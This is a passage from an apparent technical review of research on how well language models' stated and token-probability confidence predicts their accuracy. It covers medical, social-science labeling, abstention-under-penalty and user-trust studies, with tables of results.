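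Where token probabilities are available, they may be a better guide than stated confidence. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 2,487 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Token probability had the lower (better) Brier score in every model, though for GPT-4o the scores were close, at 0.09 and 0.10. Stated confidence was much worse in small models. It scored 0.42 for Phi-3-Mini, while always stating 50% would score 0.25.

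Multiple-choice exams are also an easier setting than open-ended advice. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (2026) covers explanations of radiology findings for patients. The models' stated certainty had almost no correlation with accuracy (at most 0.124). The models stated high confidence in 88.4% of the explanations with the worst accuracy score. The share was 61.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 93.8% for GPT-4o mini and 100% for Grok. These shares are hard to interpret alone, because a model that always stated high confidence would reach 100% even if it rarely made serious errors. The weak correlation is better evidence that a confidence threshold would have caught few of the errors.

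### Labeling text in social science

Social scientists use chat models to label thousands of texts but can check only some of the labels. In *LLM Confidence Evaluation Measures in Zero-Shot CSS Classification*, Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues (2024) tested how well confidence scores show which labels to check. GPT-4o, Flan UL2 and Llama-3.1-8B labeled the stance of tweets, the ideology of passages from political books and the framing of news about gun violence. GPT-4o's error rate was 22.6% for stance, 37.5% for ideology and 30.5% for framing.

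The researchers sorted the labels from least to most confident and plotted the share of errors found against the share of labels checked. Checking in random order gives an area under this curve of 50%. With GPT-4o's ratings from 0 to 100, the areas were 66.3%, 64.6% and 59.0%. For the other two models, the areas were between 46% and 55%, close to the 50% from random order.

This area is not the AUROC, but the two are closely related. If ε is the error rate, then

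area = ε/2 + (1 − ε) · AUROC

GPT-4o's ratings had AUROCs of about 0.71, 0.73 and 0.63. They were useful for deciding which labels to check first, but many errors would still have been near the end of the queue.

The gap between the log probabilities of the two most likely labels worked better on average than either kind of rating. Its area across all models and tasks was 64.2%, compared with 55.0% for numerical ratings and 55.6% for ratings in words. Combining these gaps across the three models raised the average to 66.8%. In the stance task with Flan UL2, about half the errors were among the 20% of labels with the lowest confidence by this combined score.

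*JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) repeats seven published political science studies with three current systems. Only part of its calibration evidence concerns stated confidence. JEV, a commercial classifier, writes no text and returns a probability for each answer option. For GPT-6 Luna and the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B, the paper mostly uses token probabilities. These two models wrote probabilities in their replies in only one task, sorting 37,709 terrorist incidents into nine types of attack.

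On that task, GPT-6 Luna's error rate was 29.1% when the prompt gave only the names of the types and 25.7% when it included definitions. JEV's error rates were 28.5% and 27.9%, and Qwen's were 32.0% and 31.1%. Luna's stated probabilities were better calibrated than JEV's, and they separated right answers from wrong ones better than Qwen's did.

Luna's token probabilities did much worse. Denney and DiGiuseppe compared them with JEV's probabilities on eight other tasks that involved reading a text, and Luna had the higher ECE on all eight when each question was asked once. When Luna rated countries on indicators of democracy from memory, it gave its chosen ratings an average probability of 0.91, but only 52% matched the expert codes. This suggests that Luna's written numbers are the better choice, but the researchers never collected both kinds of confidence on the same task, so the difference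 may be due to the tasks.

Their results also support presenting the texts in both orders and averaging the probabilities when a question compares two texts. On pairs of survey answers, Luna's calibration was worse than JEV's when each pair appeared in one order, but about equal when the researchers averaged over both.

### Prompts that state the penalty for a wrong answer

A developer can also let the model decide whether to answer by stating in the prompt what a correct answer, a wrong answer and a refusal are worth. The model should then answer only when its chance of being correct exceeds a threshold set by the penalty for a wrong answer (see the theory section).

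In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested six models from the GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 families on multiple-choice questions from MedQA, MMLU and GPQA. In the strictest of the four main settings, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 8 and a refusal scored 0, so answering had a higher expected score than refusing only when confidence was above 8/9, or 89%. The table gives the average score per question in that setting.

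| Prompt | MedQA | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty not mentioned | −0.62 | −0.41 | −3.66 |
| Penalty stated | −0.57 | −0.36 | −3.47 |
| Separate calls for answer, confidence and decision | −0.16 | 0.01 | −1.31 |
| Refusing every question | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Stating the penalty barely helped. Splitting the task into three calls helped much more, but even then MMLU was the only benchmark where the average score beat refusing every question, and the margin was small.

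In one extreme setting, a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so the models could never gain by answering. They still refused only 6–42% of the GPQA questions. When the same scoring was presented as a pure gamble on four boxes, with no question to answer, they refused 93–99% of the time, which shows that they could do the arithmetic. With small penalties they made the opposite mistake and refused some questions even though a random guess would have gained points on average. Wu and colleagues therefore advise removing the option to refuse when guessing would raise the expected score.

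They also found that the confidence call worked better when it showed the model only the letter of its answer. Adding the reasoning increased ECE and lowered the final score in 10 of 12 comparisons.

A newer study, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), compares each decision whether to answer with the model's stated confidence. It tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, with penalties from 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least 10/11, or 91%.

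The models answered nearly every question at every penalty, and usually did so even when their stated confidence was too low to justify it. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, their decisions were consistent with their stated confidence in only 12–62% of cases, depending on the model. GPT-5-nano's average confidence was 51%, far below the threshold for answering at any of these penalties, but only 19% of its decisions were consistent with its ratings. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

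Wang, Zhou and colleagues then applied the threshold outside the model, using the same stated confidence, and every model's score rose. On a scale that divides points by one plus the penalty, GPT-5-nano improved from −0.688 to −0.004 and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.517 to −0.169. All ten models still scored below zero, the score for never answering, because too many wrong answers had a stated confidence above the threshold.

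A model can abstain often without following the threshold set by its prompt, as Moon found with 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt offered t points for abstaining, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so t is the confidence above which a model should answer. With t at 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less often at the higher threshold.

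The models' stated confidence had little influence on their decisions either. They answered only about 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. Moon also told the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they scored 0.04.

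Larger models respond more, but the wording still matters. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* describes prompts that told models to abstain when their confidence was below a threshold, which varied from 0 to 100%. The prompt written for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on less than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases, and 13 of them produced abstention rates above 80% at the highest threshold. They used the most effective one for the main experiment, so a developer should not expect the same results from a first attempt. Developers can avoid the problem with one line of code that compares the model's reported confidence with the threshold.

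### How readers respond to confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people questions with a model's answers and explanations, but no confidence numbers, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, taken from token probabilities and P(True).

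| Model and questions | AUROC of model confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had information about their likely errors that their explanations did not convey. Readers also greatly overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The overestimate was larger because the researchers chose questions across a range of confidence levels. The models answered only 50–63% of these correctly, and readers used to more reliable answers had no way of knowing that.

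In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers trusted answers least when the explanation began with "I am not sure" and most when it began with "I am sure". They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement of confidence. Average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, so the extra text did not help readers spot errors. Showing users the "reasoning" field of the example prompt may therefore increase their trust without improving their judgment.

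Matching the wording to the model's confidence narrowed both gaps. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the responses to explanations whose wording happened to match the model's confidence. Readers' estimates became better calibrated, but their answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Across these experiments, readers chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. The calculation above assumed that the person always finds the right answer, which these readers did not.

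People interpret a stated confidence number in different ways, even though it is more precise than "I am not sure". Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight users of AI systems for *When Should I Trust This?*. Some understood a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer.

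The same researchers then showed each of 5,151 American adults one chatbot reply about plant care, a physics problem or a drug dose. Some people saw a confidence of 85% or 30%, while others saw labels, sources or no indicator. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of replies at 3.77 on average when the indicator showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. These averages combine numbers and words, whose effects did not differ significantly. Correct replies were also rated 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, so the confidence shown affected ratings about as much as whether the reply was correct.

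The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the reply was correct, so the experiment shows how readers react to a confidence indicator, not whether a well-calibrated one would help them. Other recent experiments also found small effects. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's confidence in their own decisions averaged about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compares uncertainty displays that range from single tokens to the whole reply, and reports no significant difference in how much people trusted the model's answers.

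Learning the correct answer had a far larger effect. When Warren and colleagues revealed whether the reply was right, average trust rose by 0.45 points for correct replies and fell by 1.42 for incorrect ones. The fall was larger among people who had seen high confidence, partly because they had started with more trust. In the interviews, people found low confidence in a correct answer confusing but acceptable, while high confidence in a wrong answer made some want to stop using the system.
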